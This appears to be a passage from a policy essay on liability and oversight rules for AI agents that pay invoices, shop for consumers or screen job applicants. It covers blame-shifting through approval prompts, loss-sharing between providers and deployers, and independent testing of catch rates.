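If the law treats an approval as proof that the overseer accepted the risk, a provider can use even a useless prompt to shift blame to the overseer. Green describes the same shift of blame in governments' use of algorithms. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The technology companies blamed the officers who had used the system, and the police chief blamed "sloppy investigative work", although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

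Green would make staff's responsibility depend on whether they could reasonably have done the oversight expected of them, rather than give them complete immunity. He argues that leaders who had no evidence that staff could do it shouldn't be able to blame them. Similar ideas appear in proposals for private contracts. Rodriguez de las Heras (2025), one of the reporters on the European Law Institute's project, includes allocating risks to the system's operator in a list of principles for automated decisions. Article 22 of the institute's model rules limits when a consumer is responsible for an assistant that behaved in ways they could not reasonably expect.

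Making a provider cover its customers' losses could change its priorities. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers like the wholesaler, each receiving two false invoices a year for $8,000 apiece, and clerks catch 80% of them. Customers then lose $3.2 million a year in total. If the provider has to cover this, a clearer prompt that raises the catch rate to 95% saves it $2.4 million a year. The provider saves nothing if customers bear the loss, and its engineers still have to spend some time on the prompt.

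Contracts alone are unlikely to produce this result. GFMA warns that financial institutions may lack the bargaining power to get protective terms from AI providers, and a forty-person wholesaler has much less. The European Law Institute says it has been working on model terms for businesses as well as consumers, but a provider can decline to use them.

If the provider bears full liability, the wholesaler always gets its money back and has less reason to give the clerk time for careful checks. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, thought some of the institute's liability rules might be too burdensome for suppliers and discourage innovation. Courts might also reinforce a poor design if they judged a provider by whether it used the same prompt as everyone else.

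### A sample rule for the purchasing agent

These options can cover for one another to some extent. Required functions limit the damage when the clerk misses something, tests show how often that happens, and liability gives the provider a reason to improve the results. A rule for agents that pay a business's invoices could combine them as follows:

A law could require the provider to enable the deployer to stop the agent, cap its spending and cancel unexecuted payments, and require the agent to log every payment and approval. It would bar the agent from paying a new or changed account merely because nobody objected. Each year, an independent tester would send unannounced false invoices to a sample of consenting customers and publish the product's catch rate and false alarm rate. A provider whose product missed the regulator's target for either rate would have to correct it within three months.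 Using the regulator's model interface would satisfy that duty for two years, but this protection would lapse unless new tests of the model met the targets. The provider would bear 80% of each loss to fraudsters and the deployer 20%, even if an overseer had approved the payment, unless the deployer colluded or switched off a safeguard without the provider's encouragement. No contract could change these shares.

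A provider could meet the rule with an approval prompt, a check with the supplier's bank, a second AI system or some combination of these, as long as the product passes the tests.

Nobody has tried this combination, so any estimate of the money it would save is a guess. The spending cap and the second paragraph are probably the most dependable parts, because they don't rely on the clerk's attention. Honest suppliers would rarely have to wait, because new and changed accounts make up a small share of the wholesaler's payments. The rule would do less to stop an invoice for goods nobody ordered if the account number looks familiar, at least until testers include that kind of fraud in their tests.

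**Checking compliance.** An inspector could test the stop control and the cap in an afternoon without visiting the wholesaler. If the tester sent five false invoices to each of 200 customers and 80% were stopped, the margin of error would be at least about 2.5 percentage points. Logs of ordinary payments and suppliers' complaints would provide the false alarm rate. A new provider with eight customers would have only 40 tests and a margin of about 12 points, so the model interface would be most useful to such firms.

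A provider would game the test by volunteering its most careful customers, so the tester would have to choose them. An agent that held up every invoice would miss the false alarm target. The words "without the provider's encouragement" are there because banks' handling of overdrafts showed how persistently a firm can urge customers to give up a protection. The most likely loophole is the definition of an agent. A provider could have its software prepare each payment and leave the clerk to press "send", then argue that the clerk made the payment. The law should therefore also cover software that prepares payments.

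The targets and the model interface would be in the regulator's own rules, which are easier to amend than a statute. The second paragraph is the most likely to become outdated, because fraudsters may find a better trick than changing a bank account. Even then it would do little damage, since it would only delay a few payments. The larger risk is that the regulator fails to update its tests and providers gradually learn to pass the old ones.

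### A shopping agent at home

For a consumer's own agent, the rule needs to use hired testers instead of unannounced tests on customers. The testers could use the agent in test shops that contain traps, such as a free trial that turns into a subscription. The regulator could add a standard like the one Willis proposed: at least 80% of customers whose agent has just spent money under a standing permission should know that the permission exists and how much it lets the agent spend.

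The provider may also earn a commission when the agent buys, a conflict of interest that the wholesaler's software company doesn't have. The consumer version should therefore require providers to disclose commissions, and apply California's symmetry standard so that refusing a purchase is as easy as accepting it. For unusual purchases, it could adopt the European Law Institute's choice between confirmation and objection, but with a minimum time to object.

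The consumer should bear much less than 20% of the loss, perhaps a small fixed amount, since a household can't easily absorb an $8,000 mistake. Tang was concerned about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. A shop that packed and shipped an order in good faith shouldn't lose money because someone else's software malfunctioned, so the law could let it recover its costs from the agent's provider.

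### A hiring agent at work

Sharing losses between provider and deployer would leave out the rejected applicant, the main victim of a mistake by the wholesaler's hiring agent. Green's demand for evidence before deployment is much more important here. The provider should have to show that managers reviewing a realistic number of applications catch bad rejections, and the wholesaler should have to give its manager about as much time per application as managers had in the provider's study. If the study allowed three minutes each, 400 applications would take 20 hours, and a firm that scheduled one afternoon would break the rule.

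Planted tests with invented candidates can't settle borderline cases, so the authority would have to look for patterns in those decisions, such as whether managers overturn rejections of men more often than rejections of women. Applicants would also need a right to have someone else review the decision, and a manager's approval of a rejection shouldn't protect the firm from a discrimination claim.

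Public approval is harder to adapt. The AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and a legislator could give those representatives a right to see the test results and object. But those representatives act for the firm's current workers, not the applicants it rejected. An equality body or labour inspectorate would be better placed to examine the evidence on the applicants' behalf.
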